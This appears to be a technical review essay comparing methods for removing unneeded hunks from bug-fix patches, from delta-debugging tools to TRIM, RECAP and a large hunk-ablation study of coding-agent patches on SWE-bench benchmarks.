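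Other cases are more debatable. One fix adds a call that can raise an input/output error, and Java requires the surrounding methods to declare that error. The experts left the declarations out, but Jiang and colleagues count them as part of the fix because the program won't compile without them. In one of BugBuilder's four flawed patches, the developers had moved two variable declarations out of a loop, and the repaired loop condition needs one of those variables. Jiang and colleagues count that move as surplus, though they admit this is controversial.

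### Splitting changes by syntax and meaning

Three years before BugBuilder, *Automated Patch Extraction via Syntax- and Semantics-Aware Delta Debugging* (Hashimoto, Mori and Izumida, 2018) presented DDJ, a tool that reduces the changes with delta debugging instead of trying every subset. DDJ first compares the syntax trees of the two versions and uses rules to group changes that depend on each other, so fewer of the subsets it tries are broken programs. According to the tool's documentation, *DD/Java*, the user supplies a good version, a bad version, and scripts to build and test the program.

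Hashimoto and colleagues compared DDJ with a delta debugging tool that splits changes by lines of text:

| Data | Size of extracted patch | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| 194 Defects4J fixes | 50% smaller | 5% more |
| 8 real regressions | 73% smaller | 40% more |

The gain is therefore in the size of the result, and it costs some extra testing.

The rules miss some dependencies. Song, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *C2D2*, report that DDJ has about 500 rules and give an example where they fail. One change adds code that passes a new kind of error to a method, and another widens the method's parameter to accept it. Undoing only the second change leaves a program that doesn't compile, but DDJ treated the two as independent.

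When several subsets of a commit's changes pass, DDJ still returns one of them, because it uses ddmin. If a commit contains a fix and an untested feature, for example, DDJ can drop the feature, whereas BugBuilder returns no patch. Delta debugging therefore produces a result for many more bugs. When Song and colleagues ran ddmin with DDJ's grouping on the same 809 bugs, it finished within two hours on 658 of them. But a finished search is weaker evidence than a BugBuilder patch, because the discarded changes may contain a different fix.

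Song and colleagues' own tool, C2D2, also estimates which changes depend on each other as it runs, and it finished on 702 bugs. Its result matched the human patch in 210 cases, was a smaller part of it in 249, and differed otherwise in 33. They judged all 33 correct, because those bugs could be fixed in more than one way. For the remaining 317 bugs, C2D2 either returned a result larger than the human patch or did not finish.

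They count the 249 smaller results as better than the human patches, which is doubtful. By their definition, the search starts from the fixed program and looks for the smallest set of changes whose removal makes the bug's test fail again. If a fix needs two hunks together, removing either one is enough, so the search could return half of the fix and score it as an improvement. Applying the returned changes alone to the faulty program would show whether they are sufficient. (The same comparison lists 12 of BugBuilder's patches as better too, although those are the 12 that were larger than the human versions.)

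### Fixes that really do need several hunks

A patch with many hunks may contain no surplus at all. Nashid and colleagues collected the 372 Defects4J bugs with multi-hunk fixes into a dataset called HUNK4J. The median fix has three hunks, and they are often some distance apart:

| Location of the hunks | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Within one method | 59 |
| In one file, but not all in one method | 185 |
| In several files of one package | 67 |
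| Across several packages | 61 |

The extremes are a jsoup fix with 47 hunks and a Jackson Databind fix with 26 hunks across 16 files, which changes how the program handles errors.

These are hand-cleaned patches, but Nashid and colleagues did not test whether each hunk was needed. Yang and colleagues had run a similar test on an earlier release of Defects4J, with 395 bugs. Their tool, DEPTEST, discards changed lines that the bug-revealing tests never run, then uses delta debugging on the rest. It shrank 162 of the patches (41%). Of the 245 patches with more than one hunk, 68 lost at least one, including 28 that were reduced to a single hunk. The other 177 (72%) kept all their hunks.

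That 72% probably includes some surplus. DEPTEST works line by line without regard to syntax, and on Math 65 it removed one line where Yang and colleagues say it should have removed seven. It also discards repairs that have no test. One of the three hunks in the patch for a bug called Time 2 fixes a second bug that none of the failing tests exposes, and DEPTEST drops that hunk, though a maintainer would presumably want to keep it. Yang and colleagues checked 81 of the shrunken patches by hand and found no missing part of a real fix, but they define the bug as whatever the failing tests expose.

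Hunks can also be needed for different reasons. In Chart 14, each of the four hunks repairs a fault with its own failing test. In Mockito 13, one hunk changes a condition and another adds an else block, and Yang and colleagues classify the two edits as dependent on each other. Reverting one hunk at a time would show that every hunk in both patches is needed. Recording which tests fail after each reversal can help distinguish the two cases, because reverting separate repairs should bring back different failures, while reverting either half of a single repair should bring back the same one.

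## Shrinking agent patches for Linux kernel bugs

Unlike a developer's commit, an agent's patch comes with a record of every edit made and every test run along the way. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, use this record to choose which parts of a patch to try removing. Their tool, also named TRIM, starts from a patch that passes its tests and removes edits as long as the tests keep passing.

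They ran it mostly on Linux kernel crashes from Live-kBench, a set of 534 bugs that Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, collected from an automated system that tests the kernel with many generated inputs. Each bug has a script that reproduces the crash, which serves as the oracle. Compiling and testing one patched kernel takes about 30 minutes.

The script is a fairly weak oracle. Many kernel crashes happen only some of the time, so Huang and colleagues run the script 25 times on each patched kernel. If a bug shows up in only one run in twenty, there is still a 28% chance that all 25 runs are clean. The script also exercises a single input, and a patch can stop the crash by breaking whatever feature that input was using. When Huang and colleagues tested three agents, the first attempts stopped 74% of the crashes, but only about 20% of the patches were equivalent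 to the developers' fixes. (A language model judged this, and the standard was strict: apart from variable names, the structure and logic had to be the same.)

### Two oversized patches

One of Mathai and colleagues' examples is a memory leak in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. The function map_create allocates memory for a map, a data store for these programs, and then checks the rest of the request. If the request gave the size of a hash but not the hash itself, the function returned an error without freeing the map. Davis (2025) fixed the leak in the patch *Plug a potential exclusive map memory leak*, which replaces the return statement with one line that records the error and another that jumps to the code that frees the map.

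SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, fixed the same leak with 21 changed lines in five hunks of one file. The test failed after the first two rounds of editing, but the agent left those edits in place. In the third round it made three more edits, and the test passed. One of those three contains the same three changed lines as Davis's patch, and it fixes the leak without any of the other edits. Nothing in the patch shows a reviewer which of the five hunks fixes the leak.

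The other example, sympy-15017, is a SWE-bench task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The agent's patch had five hunks across three files, but one changed line was enough. The agent made that edit first and added the rest later. Unneeded edits can therefore follow the fix as well as come from abandoned early attempts, so the order of the edits is not enough to identify the fix.

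### How TRIM searches

TRIM first replays the trajectory, including any edits the agent undid, to find the edits that survive in the final patch. It then groups these into edit sequences. Each sequence contains the edits made between one test run and the next, and is roughly one attempt at a repair. The smallest unit is an edit action, a single editing command from the agent.

The search then makes removals at three levels, from coarse to fine. With S as the set of surviving edits and O as the oracle, it looks like this:

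```
trim(S):
    for each level in (edit sequence, file, edit action):
        repeat:
            group the edits in S into units u1, …, um at this level
            for each unit u, from um back to u1:
                if O(S − u) = 1 and the patch gets shorter:
                    S = S − u
        until a full pass removes nothing
    return S
```

At the file level, a unit contains all the remaining edits to one file, no matter when the agent made them. Each successful removal is permanent, so later tests run on the smaller patch.

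On the memory leak, the algorithm would proceed as follows:

| Run | Edits removed | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third sequence (three edits) | Fails | Restore |
| 2 | Second sequence | Passes | Drop |
| 3 | First sequence | Passes | Drop |
| 4 | Last edit of the third sequence | Passes | Drop |
| 5 | Middle edit of the third sequence | Passes | Drop |

The first edit of the third sequence remains, and removing it would give the original program, which leaks. The file level adds nothing because the patch changes only one file. Grouping edits saves time only when a single removal can discard many of them, and here dropping the five edits one at a time would also take five runs. Mathai and colleagues instead contrast this search with the 32 possible subsets of five hunks.

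Working backwards helps because later edits tend to depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent adds a helper function and later adds a call to it, and neither matters for the bug. The search can remove the call and then the function, but if it tries the function first, the program won't build and the function stays. The agent might also have written the call before the function, and then working backwards fails to remove the function on the first pass.

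This is why TRIM has two versions. The repeated version, shown above, goes back over the edits until a full pass removes nothing. It guarantees a 1-minimal result. The other version makes one pass at each level and gives no such guarantee. In the worst case, the number of test runs grows with the square of the number of edits for the repeated version, and in proportion to the number of edits for the single-pass version. (Strictly, the repeated version also keeps an edit if removing it would not shorten the patch, even if the tests pass.)

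The guarantee applies to edit actions, which do not always correspond to hunks. If an agent replaces a whole function with one command, TRIM has to keep or drop the entire replacement, even if only one line of it matters. One command can also change several places in a file, which TRIM can't separate, though delta debugging on hunks could. Mathai and colleagues therefore regard their reductions as a lower bound on what the tests would allow.

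### The cost compared with delta debugging

To find out whether the trajectory helps, Mathai and colleagues also adapted delta debugging to work on the hunks of the final patch. They compared the methods on patches from CrashFixer, an agent built for kernel crashes:

| Method | Changed lines removed | Kernel runs in total | Most runs for one bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM, repeated passes | 32.9% | About 2,600 | 16 |
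| TRIM, single pass | 32.0% | About 2,400 | Not given |
| Delta debugging on hunks | 31.5% | About 5,200 | 43 |

The repeated version of TRIM removed 5.63 lines per bug and delta debugging removed 5.39, a difference that could easily be chance. The main gain is in time, since at half an hour per run, 43 runs take over 21 hours and 16 runs take eight hours.

The two versions of TRIM produced identical patches for 96.4% of the trajectories, so the 1-minimality guarantee rarely changed the patch here. The guarantee required about 8% more runs, which seems reasonable if someone wants to claim that every remaining edit is needed.

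It is less clear how much of the saving over delta debugging comes from the trajectory. The patches were small, averaging about 17 changed lines, and ddmin can take more runs on a small patch than dropping one hunk at a time. Mathai and colleagues did not test that simpler search. Their results do show that someone with only a finished patch, such as a pull request reviewer, can get nearly the same reduction from delta debugging, though it takes longer.

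### What TRIM removed, and what it may have broken

TRIM can only start from a patch that passes. Together, the agents repaired 433 of the kernel bugs, but Mathai and colleagues excluded 140 whose patches consisted of a single edit. The percentages therefore cover only the remaining 293 bugs and would be lower if all 433 were included.

After trimming, a language model compared each patch that stopped the crash with the developers' fix, taking a majority of nine votes. Converting the published rates to counts out of 534 bugs gives:

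| Agent | Lines removed, sequences only | Lines removed, full search | Matches before trimming | Matches, sequences only | Matches, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 16.4% | 32.9% | 120 | 133 | 125 |
| SWE-agent | 5.6% | 17.9% | 123 | 125 | 122 |
| OpenHands | 13.3% | 26.6% | 115 | 116 | 109 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 17.4% | 26.0% | 107 | 108 | 105 |

The last two columns give some reason to doubt Mathai and colleagues' conclusion that trimming does almost no harm. Removing whole sequences increased the number of matches for all four agents, which makes sense if those sequences were failed attempts. Going on to remove single edits then reduced the number for all four. Each change is small and the judge makes mistakes, but the most likely explanation is that the finer search sometimes removes code that the developers also wrote but the crash script never checks.

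Most of the successful patches did not match the developers' fix even before trimming. If trimming one of those breaks something the script doesn't test, the patch counts as a mismatch both before and after, so the damage goes unnoticed. Some of the lines that TRIM removed may therefore be useful.

The tests are better on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Mathai and colleagues started with 333 successful patches SWE-agent had written with Claude Sonnet 4. TRIM could use only the tests the agent had written and run during the repair. Of 330 successful repairs, 327 still passed the benchmark's hidden tests afterward, and TRIM reduced 18 patches to exactly the developers' fix.

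TRIM's 99.1% success rate includes 237 patches that it left unchanged, so the three failures come from only 93 patches that it altered. The hidden tests also included only the fail-to-pass tests, which are not designed to catch damage to other features. Goel and colleagues pruned 2,495 patches using the agents' own tests and graded the results with pass-to-pass tests as well, and only 86.6% still resolved the task. The agents and pruning methods differed, so the grading may not explain the whole gap, but the lower result is a good reason not to trust an agent's own tests to decide which changes to remove.

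TRIM cut 63.5% of all changed lines in these patches, but half of the removed lines were in scratch scripts for reproducing the bug, 36% were in build and configuration files, and only 11.5% were in source code. Counting only files that already existed in the project, TRIM cut 20.0% of changed lines, close to the 17.9% it cut from the same agent's patches for kernel bugs.

Mathai and colleagues attribute the surplus to leftovers from the agent's search for a fix. Goel and colleagues dispute this for code because they traced only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code units to debugging steps.

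### Asking a model to trim the patch

It would be simpler to ask a model to clean up the patch. Mathai and colleagues gave this job to mini-SWE-agent running Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small model. The agent could run the crash script to check its work, and had a budget of six hours and $5.60 for each run. They tried giving it the final patch, the trajectory, or both. The ranges below cover patches from the four original agents:

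| Method | Changed lines removed | Invalid results |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the final patch | 2.1% to 5.5% | 3.8% to 6.8% |
| Model with the trajectory | 10.5% to 13.4% | 25.5% to 44.9% |
| Model with both | 2.4% to 6.4% | 11.6% to 17.5% |
| TRIM | 17.9% to 32.9% | None |

The worst case, 44.9%, came from giving the model only SWE-agent's trajectories. The crash came back in 14.6% of those attempts, another 14.6% had mismatched files, and 12.5% produced a longer patch than the original. A model with only the trajectory has to rewrite the patch, which may explain why it made more changes and failed more often. Oddly, many results failed a script that the agent could have run before submitting.

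A simple safeguard would be to rerun the script and keep the original patch whenever the new one is invalid. The percentages of lines removed already reflect this safeguard, because Mathai and colleagues counted every invalid result as no reduction. Even with it, TRIM removed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the best of the three prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they tried only on CrashFixer's patches, removed 8.9% to 9.9% of the lines, while TRIM removed 32.9%.

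Mathai and colleagues conclude that a patch should be trimmed by searching for code to remove rather than by writing a new version. The case for search is strong when a test is available, because the test can check each removal. The failure rates are probably weaker evidence about models in general. When Goel and colleagues asked mostly newer models to drop the hunks they could not justify, this broke only 1.8% of patches, although the models missed most of the unneeded code.

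### Models trained to make smaller changes

Another approach is to get the model to write a smaller patch from the start. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted bugs into 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest fix for each. Telling models to preserve the existing code reduced the average excess edit distance, a measure of how much more they changed than necessary, from 0.195 to 0.131. The models also fixed slightly more bugs.

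Training can also make patches smaller. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for repairs that are both correct and small. In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a model with explicit signals about which code to leave alone. This reduced the average size of its edits by up to 32.6% compared with ordinary training, and the model also fixed more bugs.

These gains may not carry over to whole projects. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) examined successful patches from 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The median system changed about 2.2 times as many lines as the developers did, and systems explicitly told to keep the patch small did no better than the others. The systems differ in many other ways, so the instruction may still have some effect, but it is clearly not enough to keep patches small.

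Luo and colleagues therefore leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model to shorten its finished patches. In their tool, RECAP, this model takes the issue, the relevant code and the agent's patch, and rewrites the patch. Most of the 5,540 training examples pair a developer's concise fix with a bloated version that another model wrote. A further 533 pair a tangled commit with the bug fix it contains.

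The table shows what happened when RECAP rewrote every patch from four systems without checking the results. Size is the average number of changed lines relative to the developers' patch.

| System | Size before | Size after | Resolved before | Resolved after | Working patches broken | Failing patches repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | +18% | −10% | 254 | 258 | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | +691% | +25% | 333 | 357 | 19 | 43 |
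| Moatless | +133% | +5% | 354 | 350 | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | +127% | −3% | 359 | 363 | 19 | 23 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that the patches shrink while the number of resolved tasks mostly rises. But the totals hide the fact that RECAP broke 93 of 1,300 working patches, or about 7%. The 333 working patches from SWE-agent appear to be the same ones that Mathai and colleagues used, since the agent, the model and the count all match. RECAP broke 19 of them and TRIM broke three, though under a looser check.

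RECAP has a safer mode that runs the tests and returns the original patch if the new one fails. This mode was guaranteed to break nothing in the evaluation, because the same hidden tests decided whether to keep a patch and graded it. Those tests would not be available in ordinary use.

The alternatives that Luo and colleagues tried did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with the same information, lost between 29 and 44 resolved tasks per system. Atomizer, a tool for untangling commits, lost between 160 and 217, often because it discarded code that the fix needed. *QiMeng-PRepair* lost between 49 and 102, but this is a poor test of shortening because its model was not given the agent's patch and had to fix each bug from scratch.

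Training RECAP's model only on the paired examples made the results worse. The four systems resolved 325 tasks on average before any rewriting, and 293 when the model rewrote their patches before it was trained. After training on the paired examples, the average fell to 276 because the model had learned to shorten patches but not when to stop. A second stage, which taught the model to prefer the developer's patch over one of its own attempts, raised the average to 332. Luo and colleagues say this stage works by showing the model its excessive cuts, but that doesn't quite fit their method, in which every rejected attempt was longer than the developer's patch.

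RECAP's main problem for finding the working hunk is that it rewrites code as well as removing it. In one patch, it replaced four nearly identical if blocks with a single loop. The result is shorter than anything TRIM could produce by removing edits, but it doesn't show which of the four blocks were needed to pass the tests.

The failing patches that RECAP repaired are hard to interpret for the same reason. The agent's patch may have already contained a working fix that another edit interfered with, or RECAP's model may have written the fix itself. Testing subsets of the original hunks could distinguish the two, since a passing subset would show that the fix was already there. Mathai and colleagues studied only successful repairs, so they did not look for such cases.

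## Reverting every hunk in 7,660 agent patches

Mathai and colleagues attribute surplus edits to the agent's search for a fix. If they are right, most of the unneeded code in a finished patch should come from steps where the agent was still experimenting. Goel and colleagues checked this by tracing each hunk of a patch to the step that wrote it, then reverting the hunk and rerunning the tests. They call the method Delta Residue Attribution, where the "residue" is the set of hunks that can be reverted without making the tests fail.

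They applied it to 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, all running in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these, 6,728 solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The other 932 solve tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, where most tasks involve adding new features, so the patches have about six times as many hunks.

### From trajectory to verdict

The method first replays the trajectory by applying the agent's edits in order to the original version of every file in the patch. It records which step last wrote each line and which step deleted each missing line. Shell commands are harder to replay because a command can rewrite a file without recording the result. When this happens, the method attributes the change to the last command that names and writes the file, and reconstructs the file's contents by undoing any later edits. If that fails, the method still gives a verdict on each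 hunk in the file but can't identify its origin.

Goel and colleagues kept a SWE-bench Verified trajectory only if the replay reproduced the submitted patch exactly, which it did for 6,925 of 7,164. They then dropped 197 more because the full patch failed its control run.

They also sorted the hunks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and edits that cannot affect behaviour, such as comments. SWE-bench restores the official test files before grading, so reverting an agent's own test rarely changes the result, and 11,614 of the 11,640 test hunks were classed as unneeded. The main results cover only code because this count doesn't measure whether the tests were worth writing.

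The oracle O is the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and necessity precision is the share of hunks that are needed:

NP(P) = |{h ∈ P : O(P − {h}) = 0}| / |P|

Code necessity is the same fraction, but with only code hunks counted in the numerator and denominator. The headline figures average it over patches, so a patch with one code hunk counts as much as a patch with twenty.

Averaging per patch makes the figures look better than many readers would expect. A patch with a single code hunk always scores 1, because removing that hunk brings back the bug, and 3,781 of the agents' patches (56%) have only one. The average share of unneeded code per patch is 11%, but across all patches, 3,987 of about 15,200 code hunks (26%) are unneeded. The average score for patches with at least two code hunks, about 0.75, is probably the most relevant figure for someone trying to work out which of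 several hunks is the fix.

Only 39 hunks counted as needed because the program no longer parsed without them, and 22 more because the tests kept hanging. These counts understate how many variants were broken, because in Python a missing import or a misspelt function name causes an error only when the code runs. A variant with that fault parses but fails the tests, so the reverted hunk counts as an ordinary needed hunk. We therefore don't know how many of the needed hunks repair the bug and how many only support the code that does.

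Reverting one hunk at a time can also make hunks wrongly look unneeded when two of them each fix the bug on their own. This seems to be rare. When Goel and colleagues removed every hunk that looked unneeded from each patch at once, using a stricter oracle than the task tests, 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed. They did not check for pairs of hunks that each look needed but could be removed together.

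### Larger patches, but mostly because of tests

The median model changes 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. However, the comparison is with the developers' source patch, because SWE-bench stores their tests separately, while the agents' total includes any tests they wrote. Most of the gap disappears if we compare like with like:

| Lines counted | Median model, relative to developers | Range across models |
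|---|---|---|
| All | 2.33 times | 0.94 to 5.10 |
| Everything except tests | 1.09 times | 0.79 to 2.03 |
| Code only | 0.86 times | 0.72 to 1.36 |

On SWE-bench Verified, tests make up 61% of the agents' extra edits, code 21% and documentation 13%. On DeepSWE, code makes up 58%.

The similar figure from Luo and colleagues, about 2.2 times as many lines, probably has a different cause. They checked by hand which successful patches contained leftover tests or reproduction scripts. The four most bloated systems had between 136 and 320 such patches each, but the median system had seven, so extra tests can't explain much of the median. They also calculated a ratio for each task and then averaged the ratios, so a task with a one-line developer fix can raise the average a lot. Their systems came from the November 2025 leaderboard, and newer agents may write less surplus code.

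The agents' extra tests seem useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small faults in code agents wrote for 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the faults, whereas the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. If necessity precision covered every hunk, an agent that writes good tests would still score poorly. The average over all hunks is only 0.472.

On code alone, agents average 0.887 and developers 0.864, a difference of 2.3 percentage points (p = 0.016). Eleven of the 18 models leave less unneeded code than the developers, and three leave more. On DeepSWE the averages are about the same, at 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. By this measure, the common complaint that agents over-edit code looks wrong, at least for successful patches. But the result depends heavily on the task tests, which miss a good deal.

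### Differences between models

All three of the models that did worse than developers are versions of Gemini Flash. The table gives a selection:

| Model | Tasks resolved, SWE-bench Verified | Code necessity | Tasks resolved, DeepSWE | Code necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 65.5% | 0.748 |
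| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 21.2% | 0.798 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 resolve almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini leaves 1.23 unneeded code hunks per task and Sonnet 0.34. The ranking barely changes when the comparison covers only patches with several code hunks or when longer hunks count for more.

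Across all 18 models, code necessity is almost unrelated to the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, is −0.10. On DeepSWE it is −0.59, so the models that solve more tasks tend to leave more unneeded code. Stronger models also solve harder tasks, which alone could produce this pattern, so Goel and colleagues compared each model with the others on the same tasks. The correlation was still −0.52.

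I hesitate to conclude from this that better models write more bloated code, because DeepSWE tasks require whole features and no test suite covers everything a feature does. A strong model might handle more unusual inputs than a weak one and score lower because the tests don't cover those inputs. Goel and colleagues did not run their behavioural checks on DeepSWE, so we can't separate the two explanations.

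The agent program around the model seems to matter much less. When three of the models ran in Claude Code instead of Copilot CLI, their code necessity changed by at most 1.6 points on tasks they solved with both programs. Six GPT models in Codex CLI showed a similarly small change on DeepSWE.

### When the tests are too weak, or too strict

The developers' patches give the clearest sign that the tests are weak. On SWE-bench Verified, 434 of the developers' 1,317 code hunks (33%) are not needed to pass the tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger patches, the developers' average code necessity is only about 0.5. Experienced maintainers are unlikely to write that much pointless code, so the tests probably check only part of what the code is for.

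*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be strings, so the developers convert the password with `str()`. The original test only tries a password that is already a string, and 25 agent patches without the conversion passed. If an agent did include the conversion in a separate hunk, reverting that hunk would leave every test passing, and the ablation would wrongly mark it as unneeded.

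Gaps like this are common. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. Language models wrote the new tests, and some may reject a valid alternative fix, although the method includes a step to remove tests that depend on details of the developers' own fix.

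A test can also make an edit look more important than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named get_annotation, but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In a passing patch, the hunk that defines get_annotation will always be needed, even if the function only wraps code elsewhere in the patch. In a SymPy task, the issue describes one bug but the tests check three, so an ablation would also count the hunks that fix the other two as needed.

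OpenAI found overly narrow tests in 35.5% of the 138 tasks it audited, and tests for unrequested behaviour in another 18.8%. It chose tasks that its o3 model often failed, so the rates for the whole benchmark are probably lower.

### Comparing three versions of the program

Goel and colleagues adapted PatchDiff to find useful code that the tests miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) introduced PatchDiff to compare an agent's patch with the developers' patch. A language model reads both patches and writes tests that pass with one and fail with the other.

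In one case, SymPy reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent disabled the check in the situation where the bug appeared, while the developers corrected the check itself. PatchDiff produced a test with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version correctly rejected and the agent's version accepted.

Goel and colleagues needed to compare three versions, because their question was about a single hunk. For each code hunk that the task tests called unneeded, GPT-6.1 Sol read the issue and the change that the hunk makes, without seeing the developers' patch or the hidden tests. It then wrote short scripts, called behavioural probes, that call the affected code and print the results. Each probe ran on:

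- the program with the agent's full patch;
- the program with the agent's patch minus the hunk; and
- the program with the developers' patch.

If the first two versions print the same thing, the hunk has no visible effect. If they differ, the third version's output indicates whether the developers' program has the behaviour the hunk adds. For example, a probe might test the type guard in parse_date by calling the function with a number. If the guard changes the result but the developers' version behaves as though the guard were absent, the guard counts as an unrequested change.

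The probes covered 3,559 of the agents' 3,987 unneeded code hunks:

| Outcome | Hunks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' version behaves like the full agent patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Developers' version behaves like the patch without the hunk | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Different probes point different ways | 133 | 3.7% |
| Developers' version matches neither | 169 | 4.7% |
| The hunk makes no visible difference | 408 | 11.5% |

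Goel and colleagues reclassify the first group as needed, because the developers' program does the same thing and the tests don't check it. By that standard, more than a third of the "unneeded" verdicts were wrong. The other 2,296 hunks stay unneeded, but 82% of them change what the program does, so a reviewer can't assume they are harmless.

The unrequested behaviour is not necessarily bad. A guard that the developers never wrote may be an improvement, or it may hide an error that someone would want to see. Wang and colleagues found that 29.6% of the passing patches from three agents behaved differently from the developers' patches. They examined 77 of those by hand and judged 28.6% of the 77 certainly incorrect. In many of the rest, the issue allowed more than one reasonable behaviour.

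The probes look fairly reliable at finding changes in behaviour. As a control, Goel and colleagues probed 112 agent hunks that were needed to pass the task's tests, and the probes detected a difference every time. The results are less certain for hunks with no visible effect, since a probe can only show a difference for the inputs it tries. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 388 of the same hunks and found a change in behaviour for 81% of them, against 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

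The locations of the hunks provide a cruder check that needs no probes. About 43% of the hunks that aren't needed to pass the task tests lie outside every function the developers edited. For the other code hunks, the published totals imply about 9%. This difference is evidence that the ablation detects real excess edits, although most of the hunks it flags are in functions the developers also changed. Goel and colleagues planned to ask people which hunks they would remove, but they have no human labels yet.

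### How the agents' lead becomes a deficit

Of the 432 developer hunks the probes covered, 363 change the program's behaviour and so now count as needed. Goel and colleagues report that this cuts the developers' unneeded share from 33% to 3%, though the 3% seems to be an average over patches. Counting hunks, as the 33% does, leaves 71 of 1,317, or about 5%. The agents improve much less, so they go from 2.3 points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind.

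The reversal comes largely from the rule for deciding what is needed. The developers' patch is the reference for everyone, including the developers. When one of their hunks changes the program's behaviour, the reference version agrees with it automatically, because the reference version contains that hunk. An agent's hunk has to match a patch that someone else wrote. Goel and colleagues also report results under a rule that treats both sides alike, where any change in behaviour makes a hunk needed:

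| A hunk is needed if | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| The tests fail without it, or it adds behaviour that the developers' patch has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

Only the agents' score changes between the last two rows, because the stricter rule excludes none of the developers' behaviour.

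The 4.5-point deficit shows that agents add behaviour that the developers did not. That is a fair concern, but I don't think it means agents write more useless code than developers. The lenient rule has the opposite fault, because it gives an agent credit for any change, including a harmful one. Neither rule settles who over-edits more, which would take people judging both sets of hunks without knowing who wrote them.

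Memorisation may also help the agents under the stricter rule. OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that has memorised the developers' patch is more likely to match the patch's behaviour where no test checks it. If so, the agents' deficit under that rule would be larger on unfamiliar code.

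The task tests are usually still the better oracle for finding the hunk that fixes a reported failure. A hunk can add something valuable that the developers also added, yet be unrelated to the failure. The probes are more useful when someone wants to delete the other hunks, or when the failing test covers only part of the bug.

### Pruning with the tests an agent can see

Outside a benchmark, the only tests available are those the agent wrote and those already in the project. Goel and colleagues tried using these tests to prune each patch. They reverted one hunk at a time and left the hunk out if both sets of tests still passed, but they never removed a patch's last code hunk.

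This was possible for only 2,495 of 6,724 patches. For most of the others, the trajectory contained no test command that could run on its own, often because the agent had checked its work with a temporary script that it later deleted. In another 450 cases, the agent's tests did not pass reliably on the full patch.

On the patches where it worked, pruning removed 67.3% of the unneeded code hunks. But its precision was only 46.3%, so more than half of the 863 hunks it removed were needed. After pruning, 89.1% of the patches still resolved their task.

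Even that last figure makes pruning look safer than it is, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had a single code hunk, which the procedure was not allowed to touch. The roughly 270 failures must therefore come from the other 1,027 patches, which means pruning broke about one in four of the patches it could change.

The project's existing tests are especially poor at detecting that the fix has been removed, because they passed before the bug was fixed. When Goel and colleagues pruned the same patches with only those tests, precision fell to 22.0%. The agent's own tests check the fix, but only for the cases the agent identified. Most of the wrongly dropped hunks handled a case that neither set of tests covered.

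A more cautious approach drops a hunk only if the tests pass without it and a model fails to justify it when asked. On the patches with both kinds of result, this raised precision to 67.7%, and 98.3% of them still passed a combination of the task tests and the behavioural probes. However, it found only 27.1% of the unneeded hunks.

Given these numbers, a failing run is more useful for diagnosis than a passing one. If reverting a hunk makes the agent's own test for the bug fail, and the program still runs, the hunk probably matters. If all the visible tests pass without the hunk, it may still contain part of the fix, so someone should read it or write another test before discarding it.

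### Where the unneeded code comes from

To find the origin of each hunk, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol label the step that wrote it. The labels separate steps where the agent applies what it presents as the solution, revises that solution after feedback, tries out a hypothesis, reproduces the bug, explores the code, or cleans up. Simple rules handled some cases first, such as an edit that adds only print statements. For SWE-bench Verified, the code hunks divide like this:

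| Purpose of the step | Needed hunks | Unneeded hunks | Share unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the fix | 9,799 | 3,315 | 25% |
| Revising the fix | 1,074 | 438 | 29% |
| Trying out a hypothesis | 182 | 120 | 40% |
| Reproducing the bug | 76 | 33 | 30% |
| Cleaning up | 71 | 79 | 53% |

Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while applying the fix. They wrote only 3.9% of it (154 hunks in 55 patches) while debugging, which here means exploring, reproducing the failure and trying out hypotheses. The pattern is similar on DeepSWE, where they wrote 72% of the unneeded code while applying the fix and 22% while revising it.

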